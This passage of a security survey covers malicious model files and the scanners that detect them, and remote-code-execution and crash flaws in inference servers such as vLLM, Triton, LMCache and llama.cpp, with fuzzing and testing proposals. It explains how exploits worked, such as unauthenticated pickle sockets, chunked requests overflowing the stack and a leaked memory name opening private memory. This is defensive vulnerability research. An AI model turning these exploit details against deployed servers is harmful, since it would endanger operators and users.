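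Detection rates on real malware vary just as much. Ali and Case examined 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. ModelScan detected 29% of these, Hugging Face's pickle scanner 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. But Ali and Case found the 41 with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs each model and monitors its behavior. This biases the comparison against the static scanners, because a malicious model that did nothing during that run would not be among the 41, even if every static scanner had flagged it.

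### PickleBall's loading policies

PickleBall works out which functions a library's genuine models need and blocks everything else, rather than trying to recognize malicious files. *PickleBall* gives the example of flair, a text-processing library. One popular flair model needs functions that PyTorch's restricted loader doesn't permit, so flair turns `weights_only` off. Hugging Face's scanner marks some of the model's imports as suspicious, and a user would have to read flair's source code to learn that they are normal.

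PickleBall automates that reading. It starts from the model's class and finds the types of all its attributes, then the types of their attributes, and so on. It also collects the functions needed to rebuild these objects. From these types and functions, it builds a policy for models from that library. PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle loader on the user's machine and enforces the policy each time a model loads, which adds about 2.6% to the loading time.

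In a test on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall. Blocking a fifth of the harmless models is still a lot, and users who can't load a model may turn the protection off. PickleBall also protects only the loading of pickle files, so it wouldn't stop CVE-2025-1550 or TensorAbuse. Pickles remain common, however, and about 45% of the popular Hugging Face repositories in the study contained at least one. An attacker could also try to do harm using only permitted functions, as Digregorio and colleagues did with Keras's own utilities.

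### RE-MOAT and tracing by phase

RE-MOAT, which the Politecnico di Milano group published in June 2026, runs a model and records its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start a process or connect to a network. It relies on models being much more alike than ordinary programs. A text editor and a web browser make very different system calls, but nearly all PyTorch models load in the same way.

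The group wrote a list of expected actions for each combination of framework and phase, such as loading in Keras or inference in TensorFlow. For example, a PyTorch model may read files in its own folder and in the Python installation while loading, but it should not need to open a network connection. To make the lists, the group ran 600 models it had generated and about 1,000 from Hugging Face, and an analyst checked each new kind of action. Together, the five lists contain only 27 different entries.

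To check a model, RE-MOAT first imports the framework and completes its setup, so that these steps don't appear in the trace. It then marks the start and end of the phase with two signals and checks every system call between them against the list. On a laptop, setup took at most about 2.3 seconds, and tracing added at most about 3.2 seconds.

The evaluation had three parts:

- **Proofs of concept.** RE-MOAT detected all 31, which used TensorAbuse, eight CVEs and the TFSMLayer problem.
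- **Public models.** The group collected 88,789 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face and excluded those that needed additional libraries, which left 77,974. RE-MOAT flagged 23 while they were loading, and manual inspection confirmed that all 23 were malicious.
- **Benchmark.** On 334 models from PickleBall's dataset, RE-MOAT made no errors according to the group's own labels.

The group reclassified 21 models from malicious to harmless, so the table shows the benchmark results with both sets of labels. For PickleBall and `weights_only`, a false alarm means the tool refused to load a harmless model. ModelTracer is an earlier tool that watches for a few suspicious system calls and commands.

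| Tool | False alarms, RE-MOAT's labels (275 harmless) | Missed, RE-MOAT's labels (59 malicious) | False alarms, earlier labels (254 harmless) | Missed, earlier labels (80 malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 35 | 5 | 16 | 7 |
| Fickling | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| `weights_only` | 117 | 0 | 96 | 0 |
| PickleBall | 73 | 0 | 52 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 17 | 1 | 38 |
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |

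### How far the result without errors reaches

The low rate of false alarms is convincing. If the public models were a random sample, zero false alarms among nearly 78,000 would put the true rate below about 1 in 26,000 with 95% confidence. A low rate matters because malicious models are rare. RE-MOAT flagged about one file in 3,400. At that frequency, a scanner with ModelScan's false alarm rate of 6.3% would raise more than 200 false alarms for every malicious file. ModelScan's rate may be lower on a hub, because the benchmark may contain more unusual models.

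The evidence that RE-MOAT misses nothing is much weaker. Nobody inspected the 77,951 public models that it did not flag, and it traced only their loading, so it would have missed any attack that runs only during inference. The 31 proofs of concept are also a limited test, because RE-MOAT looks only at effects, and theirs are less varied than their methods. They reach the operating system by ten routes, but each pursues one of the same four goals as the TensorAbuse attacks.

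Most of the relabeling is reasonable under RE-MOAT's threat model, which covers only attacks that take control of the host. Of the 21 models, 18 only print a message or do something similar. Earlier researchers called them malicious because they prove that a file can run code, but they do no damage. Another model always stops with an error before its payload runs. The last two cases are less clear. One model prepares malicious code without executing it, and the other tries to run a script that is missing from the dataset. That file might have been dangerous if the script had been there.

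The group also removed three malicious models from the benchmark because their payloads work only on Windows, while RE-MOAT runs on Linux. That is fair when comparing tools on Linux, but these models show that a trace can miss behavior that occurs only under certain conditions. A payload could also depend on the date, the hardware or a particular input. ModelShield has the same limitation. It generates suitable inputs for each model, such as a random image for a vision model, but a random image is unlikely to trigger an attack that requires a particular one. Ali and Case report that the payloads ModelShield missed on PickleBall's dataset never ran or did nothing malicious, and they consider static analysis necessary for payloads that never execute.

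RE-MOAT has no defenses against models that try to detect or avoid tracing. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* acknowledges this and says there is no evidence of such models in circulation. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a model that successfully hid its behavior would be hard to find.

A static scanner can partly fill this gap because it can find a suspicious function in a file even if the function never runs. PickleBall instead enforces its policy on the user's machine at every load, so the policy would apply to a Windows-only payload when it loads on Windows. RE-MOAT's lists could work similarly if they stayed active while people used the model. RE-MOAT suggests this, along with a faster tracing method. Such a monitor could stop a model at the moment an unusual input triggered the attack.

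## The inference servers vLLM and NVIDIA Triton

vLLM is an inference server for language models, written in Python. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, whose core is in C++, runs models from any major framework. To attack one, nobody has to get a model file onto the machine. The attacker can be an ordinary client who sends an odd request, or someone on the same network who reaches a port that clients were never supposed to use.

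### How an inference server is built

According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, a request passes through three kinds of process:

1. The API server receives the HTTP request, splits the text into tokens, and loads any images, audio or video.
2. The engine core decides which requests to run next. It also manages the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed.
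3. A worker process for each graphics processor holds the model's weights, or a share of them, and does the computation.

A vLLM server with four GPUs typically runs six processes. With eight GPUs and four copies of the model, it runs 17, including a coordinator. The API server and the engine core exchange messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library. If the model is spread over several machines, some of the internal traffic crosses the network.

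Developers often leave passwords and encryption out of these internal channels because they assume that only the server's own processes can connect. According to vLLM's security guide, all traffic between machines is insecure by default, and operators should put the machines on an isolated network.

That assumption can fail even when an operator has tried to follow the advice. One vLLM component, PyNcclPipe, let the operator choose a private address for its connections and passed the address to PyTorch's TCPStore, a service that helps processes find one another. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, PyTorch used the address only on the client side but listened on every network interface. PyNcclPipe also unpickled the data it received, which could let an attacker run code. PyTorch's developers considered listening on every interface intentional, so vLLM's developers worked around it.

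An operator can require an API key on vLLM's public interface, but vLLM checks it only on routes that begin with `/v1`. The `/invocations` route offers the same inference without a key, and `/pause` lets anyone who can reach the server stop it from generating text. The guide recommends putting vLLM behind a reverse proxy that forwards only approved routes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a flaw that made it possible to bypass the key on the `/v1` routes as well. The security firm X41 found it in a source code audit.

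A client can also affect the internal processes without connecting to them if the API server passes on a value from the request without properly checking it.

### ShadowMQ

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security noticed that Meta's Llama Stack used `recv_pyobj`, a function that receives a ZeroMQ message and unpickles it. The socket required no authentication, so anyone who could send it a malicious pickle could run code on the server. Oligo then found nearly identical code in other inference servers. Oligo's *ShadowMQ*, published in November 2025, describes all of these findings.

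| Project | Record | What the developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050, October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165, May 2025 | Left the flaw in an old engine that is off by default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254, May 2025 | Added a cryptographic check that the sender knows a shared key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455, June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format |
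| SGLang | None listed | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | None listed | Had not fixed it by November 2025 |

Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed because a newer engine, V1, had become the default. According to vLLM's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*, the developers decided not to fix the old V0 engine because the repair would have been invasive and V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0. Anyone who turned V0 back on across several machines was still exposed. The flaw was harder to exploit than the one in Llama Stack because vLLM's secondary machines connect to the primary one and unpickle what it sends, so an attacker would have to control the primary machine or impersonate it.

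The evidence of copying is strong for two projects. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) calls the Llama flaw the root cause of the series, but Oligo gives no specific evidence that vLLM or TensorRT-LLM copied code from Meta. `recv_pyobj` is a convenience function in ZeroMQ's Python library, so several teams could have chosen it independently. Testers can find copied code by searching for shared file names and comments, but to find independent repeats they have to examine what the code does.

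Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets on the public internet by looking for the bytes that ZeroMQ sends at the start of a connection. Many kinds of program besides inference servers use ZeroMQ, and Oligo says only that some of the sockets clearly belonged to production inference servers.

### Turning one bug into a query

Variant analysis starts from a known bug and looks for others with the same cause. For ShadowMQ, it could work like this:

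1. The tester describes the cause without the details of the first project: a program takes bytes from a network socket and unpickles them without knowing who sent them.
2. The tester turns the description into queries. A Semgrep rule can match calls to `recv_pyobj`, and a taint query can follow data from any ZeroMQ receiving function to `pickle.loads`.
3. The queries run over many repositories, starting with projects that share files with an affected one.
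4. For each match, the tester works out when the socket opens, which address it listens on and who can connect.
5. If a new case turns up that the queries missed, the tester extends them and runs them again.

After one vulnerability is found, it can be worth searching the same repository for similar ones. vLLM can use Mooncake to share its KV cache among machines. In March 2025, OSV's *CVE-2025-29783* (2025) reported that this integration unpickled messages from any network interface, and vLLM 0.8.0 fixed it. In April, OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) reported another unsafe use of pickle in the same integration, with the maximum severity of 10, which was not fixed until version 0.8.5. A search for similar calls after the first report would probably have found the second vulnerability.

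The pattern continued in 2026. In March, CERT/CC published flaws that Orca Security had found in SGLang while auditing LLM serving frameworks. In July, CERT/CC described another in an SGLang subsystem that keeps backups for models divided into "experts". OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) covers KTransformers, whose scheduler accepted pickles on all network interfaces. Averlon's *CVE-2026-49121* covers AITER, a library for AMD's graphics processors. The AITER flaw is in `shm_broadcast.py`, which has the same name as the file behind vLLM's CVE-2025-30165, so searching for that name might have been enough to find it.

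The fourth step, working out who can connect, requires reading the documentation as well as the code. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* describes a scheduler socket that accepts only local connections by default. But every serving example in SGLang's official installation guide sets the program to listen on all interfaces, so a tester who looked only at the default would underestimate the risk.

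LMDeploy, another inference server, checked the type of each message only after `recv_pyobj` had unpickled it. Any code in the pickle had already run, as VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* points out. Version 0.16.0 fixed this by replacing pickle with JSON and checking each message against a fixed structure. Authentication on the socket would not have been enough, as HOL's *CVE-2026-76850* explains, because an HTTP request could set the address LMDeploy connected to. An attacker could have directed LMDeploy to their own machine, and it would have authenticated to that machine.

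### A pickle inside msgpack in LMCache

LMCache stores KV caches so that language model servers such as vLLM can reuse them. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server that vLLM's workers reach through ZeroMQ. On October 7, 2026, JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run code on this server by sending a single message. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, has a severity score of 9.8.

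LMCache's messages used msgpack, the format that Modular's developers had adopted to replace pickle. But msgpack lets programs define their own extension types, and LMCache defined one whose contents it unpickled. It did so while reading the message's arguments, before checking the message's type. A query for `recv_pyobj` would not match this code. A taint query could find it, but only if the tool modeled the msgpack decoder's call to LMCache's function for the extension type. The language model agents of Dong and colleagues search for variants of a published flaw without a fixed pattern, so they might handle such differences better.

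A server was open to attack from another machine if three conditions held:

- It ran a version from 0.3.9 through 0.5.5, or a release candidate of 0.5.6.
- The cache ran as a standalone server. A cache inside a single vLLM process opens no port.
- The operator had told the server to listen on an address that other machines could reach. By default it accepts only local connections.

The last condition is easy to meet because machines that share a cache need such an address. LMCache's example for Kubernetes, a system for running programs on clusters, listened on every network interface. The official container images ran LMCache as root, the most powerful user account, so an attacker's code would have had the same privileges.

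No fix was available when JFrog disclosed the flaw. By October 16, OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) listed version 0.5.6 as fixed. That version accepts only a predefined list of msgpack types and no longer unpickles anything from the socket. LMCache's developers also changed the example deployments to listen locally and the containers to run without root privileges. The vulnerable code had been in LMCache since October 2025, a month before Oligo's report, so a broad enough search at the time of the report could have found it.

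### An alloca call in Triton's HTTP code

Triton's flaws involve memory errors rather than pickle. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes how a new employee found two of them in a training exercise by running Semgrep with several public rule sets. A rule from the 0xdea set flagged calls to `alloca` in the files that handle HTTP requests. `alloca` reserves memory on the stack, which is limited in size, and returns no error when too little is left.

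Triton used `alloca` to allocate a list of the segments that held a request's body, with 16 bytes for each segment. An ordinary request has one segment, so the engineer first thought the problem was mostly theoretical. But HTTP lets a client send a body in chunks without stating the total length, and the standard doesn't limit the number of chunks. A client could therefore make the server store the body in a great many segments by sending very small chunks.

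A chunk can be as short as 6 bytes, including its framing, so a 3 MB request can contain about 500,000 of them. If each became a segment, the list would need about 8 MB, roughly the usual stack limit on Linux. A 3 MB request was enough to crash Triton in its default configuration.

The engineer confirmed this by compiling Triton with debugging information and varying the number of chunks until the server crashed. In the debugger, the number of segments matched the number of chunks. The engineer then used a test program that tried different arrangements of chunks, recorded the stack and the point of failure after each crash, and restarted the server. This produced some promising leads, but the engineer found no way to run code.

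The affected routes include the one for inference, and Triton requires no authentication on most routes by default. The two flaws, CVE-2025-23310 and CVE-2025-23311, each have a severity score of 9.8, which is high for flaws that have only been shown to cause a crash. Trail of Bits considers code execution realistic and cites one of the Triton flaws that the security company Wiz found, but this is weak support because Wiz gained access to Triton's memory in a different way.

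NVIDIA fixed both flaws in version 25.07, on August 4, 2025. Triton now puts the list on the heap, the much larger memory area for general use, and returns an error if there isn't enough memory. NVIDIA also added tests to keep the pattern from returning. At least one of the bugs had been in Triton for more than five years. Another memory flaw in the HTTP and SageMaker handlers, CVE-2025-23328, became public six weeks after the fix. According to Snyk's *Out-of-bounds Write Affecting triton-inference-server/server package* (2025), an attacker triggers this flaw with chunked requests too.

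### How a leaked name opened Triton's private memory

Wiz published its findings in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* on the day NVIDIA released its patch. The paper concerns the Python backend, the part of Triton that runs models written in Python and supports some other backends. The backend has a C++ component and a separate "stub" process that runs the model's code. The two communicate through a block of shared memory that any process with permission can open by name, so the design depended on that name staying private.

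Wiz got access to the block in three steps:

1. A very large request made the backend try to enlarge the block, and the attempt failed. The error message that Triton returned to the client included the block's full name.
2. Triton has a public feature that lets clients register a shared memory block of their own, so that the server can read inputs from it and write results to it without sending them over the network. The server didn't check who owned a block, so it accepted the name of its own private one.
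3. Ordinary inference requests could then read and change the backend's private memory, which holds pointers and messages between its two parts.

A tester who scored the two flaws separately could have given both a low priority. Knowing the block's name is of little use without a way to open the block, and the missing ownership check is hard to exploit without the name, because the name ends in a long random identifier.

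Wiz says an attacker could probably then run code by corrupting the pointers or forging internal messages, but it withheld the details. It reported the chain to NVIDIA on May 15, 2025. The fix is also in version 25.07, and operators have to update both the server and the Python backend.

Wiz found the leak during an audit of the backend and mentions no automated tool. Taint analysis could have found it if the analyst had treated the block's name as a secret source and replies to clients as sinks, which reverses the usual direction. The missing ownership check is harder to detect because the registration feature is supposed to open a block that the client names. The data flow therefore looks correct, and a tool would need a rule about which blocks clients may use.

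### Errors that reveal memory addresses in vLLM

An error message in vLLM also helped attackers. Exploiting CVE-2026-22778 to run code remotely through the video decoder required knowing where data was in memory. If a client sent an invalid image, the Pillow library raised an error, and vLLM returned the error text, which included a memory address. According to NVD, this reduced the guesses needed to defeat address randomization from 4 billion to about 8. GitLab notes that a standard installation requires no authentication and that the attack was possible even with an API key configured.

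vLLM 0.14.1 fixed the leak by removing addresses from error messages, but newer parts of the server did not all use the same cleaning function. Aizen (2026), in *vLLM*, a report to the project, found in May that two interfaces could still reveal addresses. One accepts requests in Anthropic's format, and the other handles live speech. Aizen proposed a single filter for every outgoing error, which would also cover routes that developers add later.

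### Three rounds of repairs to prompt embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. vLLM can let clients skip that step by sending the embeddings themselves as a serialized tensor, which vLLM loads with `torch.load`. An API request can therefore reach much the same code as a model file.

OSV's *CVE-2025-62164* (2025) describes a flaw in how vLLM handled sparse tensors, which store values with their positions. PyTorch 2.8.0 stopped checking these positions by default. When vLLM converted a sparse tensor into an ordinary one, a position outside the tensor's shape made it write outside the allocated memory. A client could crash the server this way and might have been able to run code.

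The first fix, in version 0.11.1, only turned the feature off by default. OSV's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) calls this insufficient because servers that used the feature were still vulnerable. GCVE's *GHSA-mcmc-2m55-j8jj* (2026) gives 0.13.0 as the version with the better fix.

The third round concerned the check itself. vLLM used a PyTorch setting that turns on validation of sparse tensors, but the setting applies to the whole process, and vLLM can process several embeddings at the same time. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73557* describes the resulting race, which could go as follows:

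1. Task A records that validation is off and turns it on.
2. Task B records that validation is on and leaves it on.
3. Task A finishes and restores the setting it recorded, which is off.
4. Task B converts an invalid tensor with validation off.

Version 0.26.0 fixed the race. Before then, a test that sent one bad tensor at a time would have passed, because the check worked whenever no other task interfered. A reviewer could have found the problem by asking which settings the two tasks share.

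### Other requests that stop vLLM

Many of vLLM's recent flaws can be triggered by a single unusual request, and the result is often a crash. A crash affects every client because they all depend on the same engine.

Some of these requests omit data that the code expects. vLLM 0.12.0 and several later versions crashed if a client sent embeddings without text to certain vision models, such as Qwen2-VL. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-55514* traces the crash to an assertion that the text's token IDs exist. A developer had added the assertion to satisfy a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched types in Python code. The request was valid, but the failed assertion stopped the engine core, which shut down the whole application, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55514* (2026). Version 0.24.0 fixed the bug.

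Vulners lists a related flaw that a client could trigger with text alone. Multimodal models use special tokens to mark where an image goes in a prompt. When a client typed those tokens without attaching an image, vLLM tried to look up a position in an empty grid. The same happened with video. As with the zero-sized tensors that crash operators, the code did not check that there was at least one element.

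Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025112850* (2025) reports that embeddings for images or other media could cause a denial of service when they had the right number of dimensions but the wrong shape. This could happen even if the model was not meant to accept such inputs.

Other requests are valid but use too much memory. Ferris (2026) reports in *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* that clients could use up the server's memory through the Nemotron-VL model without logging in. Corgea lists about 100 vLLM advisories, including one in which a single audio clip of the maximum length crashes the engine. The audio part of the Phi-4 model kept complete attention matrices in memory. These have an entry for every pair of positions in the clip, so doubling the clip's length quadruples the memory needed. A limit on file length doesn't help if developers set it without calculating how much memory the longest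 permitted file needs.

One advisory in Corgea's list, CVE-2026-114053, is more serious. A client could achieve remote code execution by setting `code_revision` in a request. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, a field of that name selects the version of a model's Python code. The operator who loads the model normally controls such settings, but vLLM accepted this one from clients as an option for processing images or other media.

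### What request-level fuzzing would need

Random bytes sent to an inference server would mostly test its HTTP and JSON parsers. To reach the flaws in how the server handles embeddings, a fuzzer has to build a tensor, change its shape or positions, serialize it, and put it in an otherwise valid request.

The fuzzer also needs several models, because much of the code for processing images and audio belongs to one model family. The crash in embeddings without text occurred only with models that use a particular way of numbering positions, and the audio crash only with Phi-4. Large models would make each test slow and expensive. For most of these flaws, a tiny model with the same architecture and random weights should be enough, since the faulty code depends on the request's structure, not on what the model has learned. Memory tests are an exception, because a tiny model uses much less memory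 than a real one.

Failures are hard to detect because the work is divided among processes. The fuzzer must watch the API server, the engine and the workers, and restart them all after a crash. Coverage counters and AddressSanitizer must also cover the native code in each process. Finding many of the flaws requires a special oracle or an unusual way of sending requests.

| Flaw | What the fuzzer has to send | How it would notice |
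|---|---|---|
| Triton's stack allocation | The same body divided into different numbers of chunks | The server crashes |
| Triton's shared memory chain | A request that reuses a name from an earlier reply | The server registers a block that the client did not create |
| vLLM's address leak | An invalid image, on every route that accepts images | A reply contains a memory address |
| vLLM's validation race | Valid and invalid embeddings at the same time | AddressSanitizer reports a write outside the tensor |
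| vLLM's crash on embeddings without text | A legal request that omits an optional field | The engine process ends |
| Phi-4's audio processing | The longest clip the server permits | Memory use passes a set limit |

The fuzzer could find the Triton chain only if it saved values from replies and tried them in later requests. An oracle that searched replies for internal names would catch the leak even if the fuzzer never completed the chain.

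Requests to the public interface would not trigger most of the ShadowMQ flaws or the LMCache flaw, because the dangerous messages arrive on other ports. A tester has to start the server in each multi-machine configuration, list the ports it opens, and check from a second machine which accept connections. Python emits an audit event whenever a pickle looks up a function or class by name. The tester can record these events while sending each port a harmless pickle in the message format it expects, to learn whether the server unpickles data from untrusted senders.

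## The llama.cpp model parser and network backend

llama.cpp is a C and C++ program that runs language models on ordinary computers. llama.cpp's README lists support for Apple, Intel-type and RISC-V processors and for several brands of graphics card. It can store weights in as little as 1.5 bits each, so large models fit in less memory. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, name LM Studio, Jan, GPT4All and Ollama among the products that rely on it, though Ollama also has GGUF code of its own. A flaw in llama.cpp can therefore affect people who have never installed it themselves.

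An attacker may be able to supply a model file, send requests to llama.cpp's HTTP server, or connect to its network backend, which lets one machine do calculations for another. All three routes reach native code that manages memory manually. Much of that code is in ggml, the tensor library that llama.cpp shares with other programs.

### The layout of a GGUF file

Unlike a pickle, a GGUF file contains no instructions to call Python functions. It has four main parts, which ggml's *gguf.md* specifies:

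1. **Header.** This holds the letters "GGUF", a format version, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries.
2. **Metadata.** These are named values, such as the model's architecture. Every string and array begins with its own length.
3. **Tensor descriptions.** Each gives a tensor's name, number of dimensions, size in each dimension, element type and position in the data.
4. **Tensor data.** These are the weights, with padding so that each tensor starts at a multiple of a set number of bytes, normally 32.

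Most of the counts in a model file are 64-bit, so a file of a few hundred bytes can declare a tensor larger than any computer's memory. The loader has to use these counts before it reads the weights.

| Field | What the loader does with it |
|---|---|
| Number of tensors | Reserves a list of descriptions and repeats a loop that many times |
| String length | Reserves memory and reads that many bytes |
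| Number of dimensions | Repeats a loop over the dimensions |
| Dimensions and element type | Calculates the tensor's size in bytes |
| Position and alignment | Calculates where in the file to read |

Problems often start when the loader multiplies or adds values from the model file. *Talos Vulnerability Report* (Cisco Talos, 2024) described a loader that multiplied the number of tensors by 88, the size in bytes of one tensor's description. Above about 2.1 × 10¹⁷ tensors, the product no longer fits in 64 bits, so the loader reserved too little memory for the list and wrote past its end. A second Talos report (2024) described a heap overflow triggered through the tensor dimensions, with a severity score of 8.8.

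### How 16 exabytes became 4 megabytes

CVE-2026-33298 is an integer overflow in the calculation of a tensor's size. An unsigned 64-bit integer holds values from 0 to 2⁶⁴ − 1. A tensor with 2⁶² elements of 4 bytes each needs 2⁶⁴ bytes, which wraps around to 0, so a later check against a maximum size would pass.

In llama.cpp the result was not quite 0, because ggml doesn't multiply all the dimensions together. It starts with the size of one element. For each dimension, it then adds the number of steps from the first element to the last, times the length of a step in bytes. llama.cpp's *Heap Buffer Overflow via Integer Overflow in GGUF Tensor Parsing* (2026) gives an example with dimensions of 1,024, 1,024 and 2⁴² + 1:

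| Part of the sum | Exact value | Value stored in 64 bits |
|---|---|---|
| One element | 4 | 4 |
| First dimension: 1,023 × 4 | 4,092 | 4,092 |
| Second dimension: 1,023 × 4,096 | 4,190,208 | 4,190,208 |
| Third dimension: 2⁴² × 2²² | 2⁶⁴ | 0 |
| Total | 2⁶⁴ + 4,194,304 | 4,194,304 |

The program therefore treated a tensor of more than 16 exabytes as one of 4 megabytes. Code that later used the tensor's dimensions could access memory far beyond what was allocated for the tensor.

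The loader had a check, but it counted elements instead of bytes. It required the number of elements to be below 2⁶³, and this tensor has only 2⁶² + 2²⁰. The advisory recommends using arithmetic functions that report overflow and limiting the total size in bytes. A loader could also compare the total with the file's length, since no real file contains 16 exabytes of weights. The advisory lists build b7824 as patched.

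### Repairs to one calculation at a time

The same parser has needed several similar fixes. In CVE-2025-53630, each tensor's size could be valid while the sum of all the sizes overflowed, as llama.cpp's advisory explains. The developers fixed that sum but missed other arithmetic in the same function. A malicious file could still make the loader reserve too little memory and then write at least 528 bytes past the end of it, according to Intruder. Build b8146 fixed this in 2026.

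Another flaw was in the code that loads a model's vocabulary. It converted a token's length from 64 bits to 32 before checking it, so a very large length could look small or negative. The code then copied the token using the original length. llama.cpp (2025) lists b5662 as the first fixed build.

Different parsers for the format can also enforce different rules. oss-sec's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that the C++ parser rejects tensors with more than four dimensions, while the project's Python reader had no limit. The advisory lists six problems, but some look less serious than their labels. The one marked critical, a missing upper limit on alignment, causes an overflow on 32-bit systems. The advisory was published on the day of discovery, which left the maintainers no time to respond first.

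Heber and Pourmal propose a shared set of arithmetic routines for HDF5 that catch overflows, and the same approach would suit GGUF. Developers would then have to review one set of routines instead of looking for every multiplication that might overflow. A static analysis rule could flag any size calculation on file data that doesn't use these routines.

### The network backend

When a model is too large for one machine's graphics card, llama.cpp can send part of the work to a program called `rpc-server` on another machine. The program keeps tensors in its memory and runs operators on them. RPC stands for remote procedure call, a request for another program to run one of its functions.

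*Exploring the Security of the GGML RPC Server* (Rohlf, 2025) describes a protocol in which each message has a command number, a length and a body. To describe a tensor, the client sends its type and shape, the address of its data, and an identifier for the buffer that contains it, which is a block of memory the server has reserved for the client. The server gave clients the buffers' real memory addresses as identifiers, which weakens address randomization. It also had no authentication.

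Rohlf proposed replacing the addresses with random identifiers, which the server would look up in a table. llama.cpp apparently did not adopt the change, because its advisory on a flaw tested in February 2026 still describes raw addresses with no such table.

### Two tensors that escaped the bounds check

That flaw, CVE-2026-34159, is in `deserialize_tensor`, which rebuilds a tensor from a client's message and should check that the tensor's data lies inside the buffer named in the message. If the buffer field was zero, the function skipped the check but kept the address from the message, so a client could make the server read or write any memory in its process. The researcher who reported the flaw used it with the leaked addresses to run commands on the server without logging in.

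The backend had lacked this check since its first version in May 2024. Researchers had already found the flaw in 2024 through two other commands, one that reads a tensor and one that writes to it. The developers added a bounds check to each of those commands, but not to the command that runs a whole graph of operators, which also calls `deserialize_tensor`. Build b8492 fixed that third path, according to Red Hat's *Bug 2453928 (CVE-2026-34159)* (2026).

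ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the command that copies one tensor to another. If the destination tensor had no elements, a client could give it an address below the start of its buffer, and the server would write there. The flaw affects builds from b11450 until b12658, which fixed it. It became public on November 26, 2026, with a severity score of 9.3.

The public description doesn't include the faulty line, but a small example shows how an empty tensor can pass a bounds check. Suppose a buffer occupies addresses 1,000 to 1,099 and the tensor's address is 900. With no elements, the tensor also ends at 900, so it would pass a check that only compared its end with the buffer's end. A program that skipped all checks on empty tensors would also accept it. The server wrote data even though the tensor was empty, which suggests that it took the length of the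 copy from the source tensor.

| | CVE-2026-34159 | CVE-2026-137567 |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual value | A buffer field of zero | A destination with no elements |
| Missing protection | All checks on the data's address | A check that the address is not below the buffer |
| Command | Run a graph | Copy a tensor |
| Effect | Reads and writes anywhere in the process | Writes outside the buffer |
| Fixed in | b8492 | b12658 |

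Such gaps return partly because zero and "empty" have legitimate uses, and developers under pressure to accept unusual but valid input can easily add an exception that also admits an attack. In 2025, Vesilehto had to change the backend to distinguish a deliberately missing link between tensors from a failure to build one, because both produced a null pointer. The March 2026 fix for CVE-2026-34159 rejected null buffers in graphs, but legitimate graphs can include tensors in ordinary CPU memory, and some users then got a "null buffer" error. rgerganov (2026), a maintainer, merged a further change on March 27 to make those graphs work again.

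Each fix also dealt with a single field or command. NVD's *CVE-2026-78147 Detail* notes that the null-buffer fix did not validate the operator or its settings, which a client also controls. Debian's *CVE-2026-86317* reports that bad dimensions trigger a failed assertion in `deserialize_tensor`. Until build b8464, an obsolete element type could make the same function divide by zero. CraftedSignal's *Use-After-Free Vulnerability in llama.cpp RPC Server* (2026) reports that the command for repeating a calculation could use memory the server had already freed.

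### Regression tests for the backend

A regression test checks that an old bug has not come back. A test that merely repeated the 2024 attacks would have passed while the graph command was still vulnerable. Three broader kinds of test would have been more useful:

- **The same bad tensor through every command.** The tester keeps one collection of invalid tensors and sends each through every command that accepts a tensor. This would have found CVE-2026-34159 when the developers fixed the first two commands.
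- **Both ends of the buffer.** The tester places a tensor just before the buffer, at its start, at its end and just past it. Each position gets a tensor with no elements, one element and as many as fit. The empty tensor just before the buffer would have exposed CVE-2026-137567.
- **A valid and an invalid version of each exception.** An empty tensor inside a buffer should work, and the same tensor with an address outside should fail. A genuine graph with tensors in CPU memory should also keep working.

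The server should reject each invalid message, remain available and produce no AddressSanitizer report. The copy command needs another test in which the source and destination have different sizes, because a copy between two valid tensors can still be invalid.

Static analysis could look for the same fault by flagging any address from a message that can reach an operator without passing the bounds check. The analysis must be path-sensitive, because the graph command did call a function containing the check, but that function skipped the check when the buffer was zero.

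### What the fuzzers cover

Google's OSS-Fuzz runs several fuzzers on llama.cpp. Fuzz Introspector (2026), a coverage report from April 12, shows how much code they had reached. A function is "reachable" if static analysis found a chain of calls to it from the fuzzer.

| Fuzzer | What it appears to test | Reachable functions | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| `fuzz_json_to_grammar` | Conversion of JSON rules into a grammar for the model's output | 675 | 76.3% |
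| `fuzz_apply_template` | Formatting of chat messages | 17 | 70.6% |
| `fuzz_grammar` | Parsing of such grammars | 285 | 14.4% |
| `fuzz_load_model` | Loading of model files | 1,103 | 5.5% |
| `fuzz_structured` | Loading of structured model files | 1,103 | 5.5% |

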